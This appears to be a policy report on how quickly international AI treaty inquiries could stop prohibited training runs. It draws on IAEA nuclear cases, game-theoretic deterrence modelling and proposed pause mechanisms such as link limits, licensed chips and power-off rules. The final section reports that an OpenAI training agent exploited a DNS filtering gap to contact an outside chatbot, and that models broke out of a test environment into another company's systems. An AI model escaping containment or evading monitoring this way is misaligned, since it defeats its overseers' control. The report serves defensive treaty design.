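Iran's first case began in August 2002, when an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites. In 2003 Iran admitted to the agency that it had conducted uranium conversion experiments it had concealed, according to the IAEA's *NPT safeguards agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020). The agency's board found Iran in noncompliance on September 24, 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, and reported it to the Security Council in 2006.

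Meanwhile, France, Germany and the United Kingdom were negotiating with Iran, which suspended enrichment for part of that period. Hibbs (2011) writes in *The IAEA and Syria* that even in 2005, some board members would not support the finding. Negotiation and the board's reluctance to rule therefore seem to explain much of the delay after 2003.

#### Syria's destroyed building

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria. Within seven weeks Syria had removed much of the equipment and demolished and buried what was left. Inspectors first visited in June 2008. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) criticizes the use of force before the agency could establish the facts, and the failure to give the agency information in time. Part of the delay was therefore the fault of governments that suspected the building was a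 reactor but withheld their evidence.

The inspectors' samples contained particles of processed uranium, which Syria said had come from Israel's missiles. The agency thought this unlikely. Syria also said that pumps at the site supplied a civilian water treatment plant. Before the bombing, however, the pumps had fed the building, and Syria laid a pipe to the plant only afterward.

After inspectors visited the site in June 2008, Syria gave them no further access and no substantive answers about it, arguing that it did not have to because the site was military. Most of the evidence in the agency's May 2011 report describes the site as it was in 2007 or during that visit. The agency needed time to check images from other governments, but the board could probably have ruled a year or two earlier. The United States urged the director general to request a special inspection, as the agency had in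 North Korea, but he did not.

The report concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, wording that many developing countries considered too weak to support a finding. According to Hibbs, the agency's experts were virtually certain, and its lawyers had added the qualification. The board ruled against Syria by 17 votes to 6, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*, so fewer than half of its 35 members voted in favor. Russia and China voted against. Both can veto Security Council action, so Hibbs expected nothing further to happen there.

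#### Iran's undeclared locations

Iran's second case began with documents about its past weapons program that Israel stole in 2018 and shared with the agency. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* describes what followed at four sites.

Inspectors sampled the first site, Turquzabad, in February 2019. In January 2020 they asked to visit two more, Varamin and Marivan. Iran refused for about seven months, saying that it would not recognize "any allegation on past activities" and later that the matter was not urgent. The agency saw apparent attempts to clean up part of Marivan from July 2019, the month it began sending Iran questions about the other locations. Iran had leveled the fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, in 2003 and 2004, so inspectors saw no point in going back.

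Inspectors found processed uranium at all three sites they sampled. By January 2021 the agency had results from Marivan and was asking Iran to explain them. Over the next four years Iran suggested, among other things, that saboteurs had contaminated the sites. Iran also said that another country had run a mine and a laboratory at Marivan, and in 2023 the agency accepted this as a possible explanation. The agency received no explanation for Turquzabad or Varamin that it considered credible.

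Bargaining also prolonged the case. In 2022 Iran said it would not return to the 2015 nuclear deal unless the agency closed the investigation. The board adopted five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024 that called on Iran to cooperate. It did not find Iran in noncompliance until the sixth, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which it adopted the day before Israel began bombing Iran.

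Even the formal procedure remained unfinished after the finding, because it includes a report to the Security Council. In June 2026, a year after the finding, the board said only that it was ready to consider the report's timing and content, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

### How much time the evidence needed

The technical work was fairly quick when inspectors could do it. In North Korea, they found the first discrepancies within about two months of starting inspections. In Iran, they finished sampling Varamin and Marivan by the end of September 2020 and were asking about the Marivan results about four months later, in January 2021.

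The inquiry into Iran's earlier weapons work gives a third estimate. The agency had pursued questions about that work for years. In 2012 it asked to visit Parchin, a military site, but did not get in until September 2015, after Iran had carried out extensive construction there. The 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran a strong reason to cooperate, because the deal could not take effect until Iran had done its part in the investigation. On July 14 Iran and the agency agreed on a schedule for twelve areas of inquiry. Iran met its deadlines, and the agency published its final assessment on December 2, 141 days after the agreement. But Iran left some questions unanswered, and the agency could not establish what had happened at Parchin.

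When inspectors had access, they took roughly two to five months to gather the evidence. The board could also act quickly once it wanted a ruling, as it did on Syria 16 days after the agency's report and on Iran 12 days after receiving the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). Most of the remaining time went to disputes over access, unproductive exchanges of letters, and governments deciding whether they wanted a ruling. In the three slower cases, more than half of the total time passed after inspectors had the main evidence.

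Some of that time was needed for legal and technical reasons. Under the model agreement, the board must give an accused state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. In Iran, the IAEA also wanted to know where the uranium had gone, and it could not learn this from the samples. Governments still disagree about how serious a breach must be to count as noncompliance. As Carlson points out, the IAEA has no accepted definition of the term, so the board has to settle part of that question in each case.

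An AI treaty could avoid some of this by defining a violation precisely. But Hibbs warns that a strict definition could leave out unexpected cases and show a would-be violator how to stay just within the rules.

### Why challenge inspections remain untested

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets deadlines much shorter than the IAEA's inquiries have taken, but nobody has tried them in a real case. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the convention's inspections. According to its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no state had requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the convention took effect, and July 2025. States worried about chemical weapons have asked the OPCW for other kinds of missions, which it has conducted ad hoc in countries including Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

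Inspectors train for challenge inspections, but many states have not made the practical arrangements to receive them. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated a point of entry for inspection teams, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies the teams could use. Only three quarters had issued or promised inspectors two-year visas, or did not require visas from them. A team might therefore lose a day or more before starting work, even if the host government cooperated. An AI treaty with a 24-hour deadline for access should make these arrangements a condition of membership.

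The IAEA's special inspections have a similar history. The agency's request to North Korea was its first for an undeclared site, and North Korea refused. It did not request one in Syria. Formally invoking such a power amounts to an accusation, so officials and governments tend to try something milder first. In North Korea, the agency spent about two months seeking an informal visit, which it thought the government would accept more easily. Drafters of an AI treaty should expect the same caution and delay unless inspections start automatically.

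### What the record suggests for AI

Four cases are too few to establish a typical inquiry time, and they are not a representative sample. Carlson counts six states that the IAEA had reported for noncompliance by 2022. One, Libya, had publicly given up its weapons program in December 2003 and was found noncompliant in 2004. A government that admits a violation leaves much less to investigate. The board discussed serious failures by South Korea and Egypt to declare nuclear work but did not find either state noncompliant. The agency's staff settled lesser cases without the board. In 1993 the director general told the Security Council that errors in states' reports were common and usually cleared up on closer investigation.

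Most false alarms at data centers would probably end the same way, within days or weeks. The long cases are more relevant to a state that is training a prohibited model, because it would have the same reasons to stall as the governments in the table.

Governments might move faster if they knew that a training run would finish within weeks. The board had less reason to hurry in Syria, where the reactor had been destroyed before the inquiry began, and in Iran's second case, which mostly concerned work from before 2004. But urgency doesn't guarantee access. In June 2026 the board called access in Iran "essential and urgent", as it had in North Korea in 1993, yet by November inspectors still could not check Iran's highly enriched uranium.

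Inspectors could also lose more evidence to delay in an AI case than in a nuclear one. Iran stopped using Varamin for uranium work in 2003 and demolished most of the site's buildings in 2004, yet inspectors still found uranium particles there in 2020. If no copies of a data center's logs were held outside it, a seven-month delay like the one at Varamin and Marivan might leave inspectors with nothing to examine.

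On the other hand, continuous monitoring would remove some of the causes of delay. Iran's two cases and Syria's began with undeclared sites, so inspectors first had to establish what each site was and whether they had a right to enter. North Korea's case, the quickest, began with declared material and a plant that inspectors were already visiting. In the running example, the flagged cluster is already declared and monitored, so inspectors could see within hours whether the suspicious activity was continuing. A mismatch between the declared inference and the device's count would resemble the mismatch between North Korea's plutonium and its waste.

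An AI treaty could also allow the kind of ruling made against North Korea. If the accused state had not opened the site by a fixed date, the council could find it in violation for refusing access, without first proving that its chips were training a model. The council could rule within days if the accused state had no veto. But pressure to meet a deadline can drive a state out of the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal 15 days after the board gave the agency a month to report back.

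## When a ruling comes in time

A ruling can stop a suspected training run only if

inquiry time + response delay < remaining run time

In the running example, the inquiry and the response take 75 days and the run has 90 days left, so the chips stop 15 days before the run would have finished.

### Run lengths against inquiry lengths

The next table compares four inquiries with three training runs on 100,000 H100s, to 10^24, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. The shortest inquiry takes a week, half the time of the fastest path estimated earlier. For the other three, the Iran deal allowed 24 days for access to a site, the test-ban treaty allows up to 130 days for an inspection, and the IAEA's first Iranian case took about three years. The comparison favors the inquiries by assuming that someone raises the alarm as soon as the run starts and that the chips stop as soon as the ruling arrives.

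| Inquiry | 7-hour run | 29-day run | 289-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Too late | 22 days to spare | 282 days to spare |
| 24 days | Too late | 5 days to spare | 265 days to spare |
| 130 days | Too late | Too late | 159 days to spare |
| 3 years | Too late | Too late | Too late |

Real cases would leave less time for an inquiry. If the alarm took 10 days and the response 15, as in the running example, the 29-day run would finish three days before it could be stopped, even with a one-week inquiry. The 289-day run would still leave time for all but the three-year inquiry. But Colossus 2 could do the same training in 20 days, and then every inquiry in the table would be too slow.

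The 7-hour run, which just reaches the treaty limit, would end before the accused state had to acknowledge a notice. Under the MIRI draft, the state has 36 hours to do so, and the cluster could complete five such runs in that time.

The natural reply is that the draft relies on continuous verification at the site to stop short runs, not on notices. This verification uses inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must also approve any run above 10^22 FLOP in writing before it starts. The 100,000 H100s would pass that threshold in about four minutes, so the inspectors would only have to notice that unapproved training was under way, and they would have most of the seven hours to do it.

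This works if someone at the site can stop the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely, but either of its two initial members could veto the decision. Secure versions of these controls did not exist when they wrote in late 2025. They expected development to take another two to five years, and fitting the controls to existing chips to take perhaps one or two more.

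### From one run to a lost lead

A ruling that arrives after the run ends can still be useful, because one new model may not give its owner a decisive lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates how long the other side would have to respond. Its author, the economist Li Gan, models an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The follower then secretly resumes development.

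*Catch-up time* is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's frozen position. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from what the leader has already done, which Gan calls diffusion. In the simplest version of the model,

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where *G* is the gap in capability, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, because the follower has less left to learn from the leader. A six-month lead can therefore take a year to erase. In the simple formula, this happens if diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

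In the full model, the countries' computing power also doubles every six months, even during the pause, so the longer both sides comply, the more chips a country has when it starts cheating. The gap in capability stays the same, but the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

The *response window* is the part of this period in which a finding can still help the leader:

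response window = catch-up time − response delay

In Gan's response, the leader restarts its own development and tries to stay ahead, instead of switching off the follower's chips as in the running example. This requires no access to the other country, but it ends the pause.

Losing a lead takes much longer than finishing most runs, so slower inquiries can pass this test. In the running example, detection, inquiry and response take 85 days, or 2.8 months. If the inquiry takes the 134-day slow path instead of 60 days, the total rises to 5.2 months, still just under the catch-up time two years into the pause. A nine-month inquiry like North Korea's would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

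A treaty with a fixed deadline for discovering violations could therefore become unsafe even if the deadline were always met. Gan's example is a rule that violations must be discovered within a year. If the follower cheated 12 months into the pause and the leader found out 10 months later, the discovery would meet the deadline, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

### Deterring a violation or stopping it

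So far the question has been whether a response would come in time after a country cheats. Gan also asks whether the prospect of that response would deter cheating, and whether both countries would pay for the necessary monitoring.

In Gan's example, each country values the possible outcomes as follows:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
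| Both countries comply | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

A cheat that escapes timely detection gets 3.2 instead of 2.5. If its rival finds out in time and restarts, both countries are back in the race and the cheat gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32 percent

At that point a gamble on 3.2 or 1.0 is worth 2.5 on average, the same as complying.

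The monitoring rate, *m*, is the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce against a country that was cheating. If *w* is the response window in months,

chance of timely detection = 1 − e^(−*mw*)

To reach 32 percent, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*, so a shorter window requires a higher rate. With a 12-month window, the minimum rate is 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

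Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from cooperating. In the example, complying is worth 1.5 more than racing, and each unit of *m* costs 27. The highest rate that both countries would accept is therefore 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. An agreement is possible only if

0.383/*w* ≤ 0.056

which means that the response window must be at least 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

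| Months into the pause | Catch-up time, in months | Monitoring rate needed | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

With no response delay, the window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, the monitoring needed to deter a violation costs more than cooperation is worth to either country.

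A 32 percent chance of detection is surprisingly low for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe. It is enough to deter a government with these values, but a government that cheats anyway still has a 68 percent chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which is more than three times what either country would pay for. Even if both spent the most they were willing to, they would detect only about 49 percent of violations in time.

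Deterring a violation therefore requires a much lower chance of detection than reliably stopping one, but how low depends on how much the other government values a successful breakout. If a breakout were worth 4 instead of 3.2, the necessary chance of detection would rise from 32 to 50 percent.

Gan leaves out any punishment that comes after the window closes, so a late ruling deters nobody in Gan's model. In practice, a late ruling might still deter a country because it could damage the country's reputation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty whose members cannot halt each other's development, and argues that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters most to a country that expects to keep trading with the others, but a country might stop caring about it if its new AI model made it powerful enough.

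### What an inquiry costs

Gan calculates that a one-month delay in the response would move the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay would move it to month 10.9. Each month of delay would therefore shorten the agreement by about four months.

Gan defines this delay as the time the leader needs to restart. This report also counts the inquiry time, which extends Gan's model but is reasonable for a treaty that asks governments to wait for a ruling. The first three rows below are Gan's results. The others use the same rule with Gan's catch-up times and the inquiry times from earlier in the report.

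| Total delay after the alarm | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| 1 month | 14.8 |
| 2 months | 10.9 |
| 75 days (running example) | About 9 |
| 149 days (slow path and a 15-day response) | About 1 |
| 9 months (as in North Korea's case) | Never |

A delay of more than about five months rules out the agreement from the start, because less than 6.89 of the initial 12 months would remain. The 149-day delay passed the earlier test, which only required the leader to respond before it lost its lead. It barely passes this one because detection is uncertain, and a country that expects to catch a cheat only some of the time needs a longer window to make the threat strong enough.

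A government could avoid the delay by acting on its own evidence instead of waiting for the ruling. This would preserve its time to respond, but it could restart a dangerous race because of a broken sensor.

Cheaper monitoring could make up for a slow inquiry. At half the cost, the agreement would last until month 25.4 even with a two-month delay, longer than at full cost with no delay. At twice the cost, the agreement would never work. The countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and let each other check. This would make cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, though it wouldn't slow a cheat down. In Gan's example, it extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

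### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan chose the values in the game and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. Gan writes that no evidence guides the survival and control figures behind those values. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from an AI Futures Project scenario. That six-month lead is close to Finke's figure of about seven months for the American lead over China.

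The result is sensitive to how similar the rivals are and how fast computing power grows. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and relied only on its own research, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. The two countries could then never reach an agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would fail at month 10.9.

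Gan also assumes, more questionably, that a country has lost once its rival passes its frozen position. But in the same simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36-month pause is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Being overtaken is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower can use it for a cyberattack or to make threats. If only reaching the final stage first matters, this violation would not be decisive, and the response window would be much longer.

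The threat to restart may not be believable either. The game assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the chance is 80 percent in Gan's simulation of the underlying scenario. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join the race, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower at first. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement works only from then until month 10.4.

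The central argument depends less on these choices. If chips accumulate during a pause, a country that cheats later can move faster, and the other side has less time to respond. In every variation Gan tries that starts with a positive window, the window is shorter after two years. The exact date on which an agreement fails is much less certain.

### False and contested findings

In the model, every finding is true and public, the monitor never fails, and the accused state never disputes a finding. For a disputed alarm, this is the model's most important limitation. Gan acknowledges that false findings could make an agreement harder to sustain, and a small extension of the same arithmetic suggests how much harder.

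Suppose the accused state can persuade others that half of all true findings are malfunctions. Monitoring would then have to produce twice as many findings to have the same effect, so the rate needed at the start of the pause would rise from 0.032 to 0.064 a month. The two countries would pay for only 0.056, so they could not reach an agreement.

False findings weaken deterrence in a different way, by making compliance less rewarding. Suppose an innocent country has a 10 percent chance of a false finding that restarts the race. Complying is then worth 2.35 on average instead of 2.5, and the chance of timely detection needed to deter cheating rises from 32 to 39 percent. If the chance of a false finding is 30 percent, the required chance of detection rises to 52 percent.

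False alarms could also far outnumber true ones. In an earlier illustration, a country had 200 monitored clusters, each producing one false alarm every five years, or about 3.3 a month in total. At the lowest rate that deters cheating, monitoring a country that was cheating would produce one true finding every 31 months, so inspectors would see about a hundred false alarms for every true one. Both inputs are invented, but if a treaty needs few true findings, inspectors could easily overlook them among the false ones.

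*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a 2026 working draft on verifying AI agreements, describes the same problem at the level of a single device. A would-be violator that can blame malfunctions has less to fear, but if the other side treats every bug as a deliberate violation, the agreement will quickly collapse. The draft recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms it typically produces, and agreeing on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that always ends by attributing the fault to error or malice. It leaves open what those investigations, the time-consuming part, would involve.

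More evidence does not always strengthen deterrence. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga et al., 2020) analyzes a defender who wants to retaliate only against the guilty party but has an unreliable signal of who attacked. Reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can weaken it, and so can pursuing too much certainty. The defender also does better if it can commit in advance to how it will respond, although it should not always promise to retaliate more after every signal.

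Unlike in their problem, the suspect in a disputed AI alarm is usually known, and the question is whether it did anything wrong. The finding about certainty probably still applies. If the council required near-proof, a violator could expect to finish the run before any ruling. Treaty drafters could set a lower standard of evidence for limited, reversible responses and a higher one for serious penalties.

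### Lengthening breakout time by limiting hardware

Treaty drafters can also slow down the prohibited run instead of speeding up the inquiry. The simplest way is to limit how many chips can work on one run. In the running example, detection, inquiry and response together take 85 days, so a prohibited run has to last at least that long for the response to come in time. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, this means a limit of about 34,000 linked H100s.

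| Largest cluster allowed | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 34,000 H100s | 20 hours | 85 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 8 years |

For a run of 10^24 FLOP to take 85 days, the limit would have to be about 340 linked chips. No large AI data center could keep all its chips linked under that limit.

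Smaller clusters conflict with another aim of the MIRI draft, to gather chips into fewer sites so that other countries can watch them and, if necessary, disable them. Scher and colleagues think a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find, one with 1,000 might be hard, and one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten add that training methods that need little data traffic make it easier to spread a run across small sites or consumer hardware. If those methods improve, a limit on cluster size will slow a violator less.

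A compromise would be to keep the chips in large, monitored buildings but connect them in small groups, with only slow cables between the groups. Inspectors would probably notice if a violator began rewiring the building for a large run. This arrangement would also hinder lawful large-scale training, which the MIRI draft mostly prohibits anyway but Plan A eventually allows.

Countries could also limit the total number of chips. The draft would let the Executive Council cap annual production at a level that allows countries to replace old chips and modestly expand approved uses, but not to build up a stockpile and then leave the agreement. In Gan's model, catch-up time falls because computing power keeps growing, and a cap would address that cause. At the start of a pause, however, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens catch-up time only from 12 months to 13.3.

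Halving diffusion helps more, lengthening breakout time to 14.9 months. But that would require the leader to keep its algorithms secret, and Plan A asks companies to disclose theirs. This openness helps countries check each other's research, but it could also shorten the time they have to respond.

A stricter option is to keep spare chips in storage, without a data center ready to run them. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest planned build for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. Adding four months to a 29-day run gives about 150 days, which is barely enough for the slow path and a 15-day response, even if the alarm sounds on the first day of construction. A smaller data center might also take less time to build. Meanwhile, the owners would have paid for chips they could not use.

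Destroying the chips would give by far the most time, but Scher and colleagues rejected it to keep existing AI services running. Letting members keep their chips also gives countries a reason to join, because the draft denies AI chips to countries that stay out. Breakout time would stay long only if algorithms did not improve much.

Destroying declared clusters would also raise the value of any chips a state had hidden. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100s has less than a tenth of the computing power of Colossus 2, but it could be the most powerful in the world if every declared cluster were gone. Countries would then depend less on fast inquiries into known clusters and more on finding secret ones.

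## How a flagged cluster would be paused during an inquiry

States could pause the flagged cluster during the inquiry, so that the inquiry would not have to finish before the training run does. This would be an *interim measure*, a temporary restriction that applies until a dispute is decided and does not prejudge who is right.

A pause changes the timing test because a stopped run gets no closer to finishing. In the running example, the alarm comes on day 10, with 90 days of training left. If the chips stop two days later, 88 days of training remain, whether the inquiry then lasts two weeks or three years. Only the pause now has to take effect before the run ends. A two-day delay would be short enough even on Colossus 2, which needs 20 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, but far too long for a seven-hour run that just reaches the treaty limit.

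If the pause expires before the ruling, it adds only its own length to the time available:

inquiry time + response delay < remaining run time + length of the pause

On the slow path, the inquiry and the response take 149 days. With 90 days left in the run, the pause would have to last more than 59 days. Slowing the run also helps, since halving its speed doubles the time left.

### Five measures, from mild to severe

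The triggers in this table are illustrative, except for the last one, which follows the MIRI draft.

| Measure | Trigger | Who carries it out | How others confirm it | Work lost | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | Any alarm | Inspectors | Their own records | Almost none | Inspectors return to routine checks |
| Stopping one job and sealing its checkpoint | Evidence that points to a particular job | The operator, with inspectors watching | The job's chips go quiet and the seal stays intact | Training since the last checkpoint | Inspectors remove the seal and the job resumes |
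| Limiting links between chips | Signs of training that inspectors cannot trace to one job | The operator's technicians, with inspectors watching | Checks of cables and switches, and network taps | Large training jobs, lawful ones included | Technicians restore the links |
| Letting operating licenses lapse | Doubts that remain when a license comes up for renewal | The licensing body, by doing nothing | Power use falls | All work on the unlicensed chips | The licensing body issues new licenses |
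| Powering off | Inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing | The operator | Power meters, cameras and visits | All work, and whatever was in the chips' memory | The operator restarts and tests the machines |

#### Extra monitoring

Adding inspectors or checking more often doesn't pause the run, so the remaining breakout time keeps shrinking. These measures suit weak alarms, which a few days of closer attention might settle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how an operator could clear itself by showing that its unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

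This standard is demanding for a large cluster. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 H100-hours, and 100,000 chips supply 144 million hours during a 60-day inquiry. The operator would have to account for more than 99.5 percent of those hours.

#### Stopping one job

The operator saves a checkpoint and ends the job. Inspectors record the checkpoint's hash, and the two sides lock the file, perhaps by encrypting it with a key that neither holds in full. The rest of the data center keeps running during the inquiry. If the council clears the job, it resumes from the checkpoint.

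In the running example, however, the accused state says it has no training job, so it would be confessing if it agreed to stop one. Inspectors could avoid this problem by listing the chips that must go idle without saying what they think those chips were doing.

A seal also does nothing about other copies. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could be confident that no one had copied an earlier checkpoint only if the data center already had strong controls on what leaves it.

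#### Limiting links

Slow links hinder training far more than inference. When chips train a model with a trillion weights, one full exchange of updates between them is two terabytes before any compression. A group of chips running inference only has to send out text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest small groups, of 128 chips for example, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still serve a large language model efficiently.

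If the limit held, one group of 128 H100s would need about seven and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 188 years to finish the 88 days of training left in the example.

Scher and Thiergart think link limits are probably feasible with minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the machines but would not have to see anyone's code. That makes link limits a good early response to a strong alarm. They also stop most large training jobs, spare most users, and don't require the accused state to reveal a model or admit to anything.

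Better techniques for distributed training would weaken this method by letting the groups cooperate over slow links. Scher and Thiergart count progress in this area among the main difficulties for verification. The limit may also constrain reinforcement learning less than it constrains the first stage of training, because generating attempts looks like ordinary inference and weight updates would cross the slow links less often. It could disrupt video generation services too, since they send out far more data than text services.

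#### Letting licenses lapse

Manufacturers could build a chip that works only while it holds a valid license, a short digital message signed by an outside body. The license would cover a fixed period or a fixed number of operations. When it ran out, the chip would stop until it received another.

The length of the license determines how quickly a pause can take effect. If licenses lasted a week and the alarm came just after a renewal, 100,000 H100s could perform another 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 24 times the treaty limit. To keep them under the limit between renewals, the licensing body would have to renew licenses about every seven hours. Shorter licenses would also make it more likely that a network fault would shut down a data center that had broken no rules.

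The chip would need a secure component that its owner could not alter. Scher and Thiergart describe a suitable starting point, a separate processor that sits beside an AI chip and can control which other chips it communicates with. A sealed enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Adding a license check would be a modest change, but the scheme depends on the enclosure withstanding years of attack by a government that possesses the chip.

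#### Powering off

A complete shutdown is the easiest measure to check. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws more than 100 megawatts, so inspectors can tell from a meter or the cooling equipment whether it is running. A shutdown also does the most damage, because it stops every lawful service on the cluster.

Inspectors should not rush to switch off the suspected chips, since a chip loses the contents of its memory when it loses power. Those contents might be the best evidence of what it was computing. Inspectors should first stop the chips from exchanging data, then copy a sample of their memory and the logs, and only then switch them off. If the accused state refuses to allow copying, inspectors have to choose between preserving the evidence and stopping the run. If the run is short, they should probably stop it.

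### The burden of doubt in the MIRI draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires an operator to power off its chips if verification cannot give sufficient assurance that the chips are not doing prohibited work. Inspectors must then confirm that the chips stay off.

This rule applies even if no one has proved a violation. In the running example, the accused state's main defense is that the monitoring device is faulty. If the device works, it has recorded a prohibited run, and the chips must be shut off. If it is faulty, inspectors have lost an important means of checking the cluster, and unless they have another, the chips must still be shut off until someone repairs or replaces the device.

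The power-off rule also changes who benefits from delay. Syria gave inspectors no substantive answers for almost three years, and the board took no action against it in that time. Under the power-off rule, a state that withheld its logs or argued over the choice of inspectors would prolong the shutdown of its own chips. A government that was telling the truth would have a strong reason to produce its evidence quickly.

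However, a pause harms an innocent state, whose data center is shut down because someone else has doubts. The state may have no easy way to resolve those doubts if the device has failed and the logs are incomplete. Much depends on how the technical body interprets "sufficient assurance". Requiring near-certainty would shut down many lawful clusters, while accepting any plausible explanation would let violators pass by supplying one. Drafters could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on tests that, once passed, entitle the owner to switch the chips back on.

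Better monitoring would make shutdowns rarer. Scher and colleagues expect built-in, tamper-resistant controls to allow more use of the chips for safe purposes, with fewer inspections. The same controls would allow a milder pause, because inspectors could restrict only the activity they suspected.

The power-off rule may also avoid the council's veto, because it depends on what the technical body can verify and does not require a finding of guilt. But the operator still has to shut off the power. If its government forbids that, inspectors can only report that the meters still show power use, and other states must decide how to respond.

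#### Disabling chips remotely

The draft allows for remote disabling, which would not require the operator's help. But the secure controls for this are still years away by the draft's estimate, and either founding member of the council could veto their use.

An accused state might also block the pause command by disconnecting the cluster from outside networks. If the chips needed regularly renewed licenses to run, a disconnected cluster would stop when its licenses expired. If each license also required both an American and a Chinese signature, either government could veto a cluster's continued operation by withholding its signature. A pause would then be very hard to obstruct, but it would also be very easy to abuse, because each government could shut down the other's data centers without giving a reason.

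### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped its frontier training while it investigated an incident. The company was training an agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps, to answer questions by searching a stored copy of the web. On September 20 the agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used the gap to send a question to an outside chatbot.

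OpenAI gave its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. According to a Japanese news report on that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the job then took about two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that an automatic shutdown should have stopped the job sooner but failed.

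OpenAI first stopped only the affected run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes its two conditions for resuming: confirming that the gap was closed and carrying out more *red-teaming*, or simulated attacks on the system. ChatGPT and the public programming interface stayed available throughout, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

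The pause lasted 11 days, until October 1, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. By then it had blocked the route at two independent layers, and it now trains frontier models without internet access. OpenAI did not resume the run that had caused the incident but planned to start a new one, with additional measures to keep the model behaving as intended, so it lost more than 11 days of work on that model.

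#### Doubt and the decision to stop

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had adopted a rule much like the draft's power-off rule. The company published it in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. When monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. As under the MIRI draft, unresolved doubt is enough to stop a run, but OpenAI's staff have half an hour to resolve it instead of weeks. If this rule covered the September alert, the stop came about two hours late.

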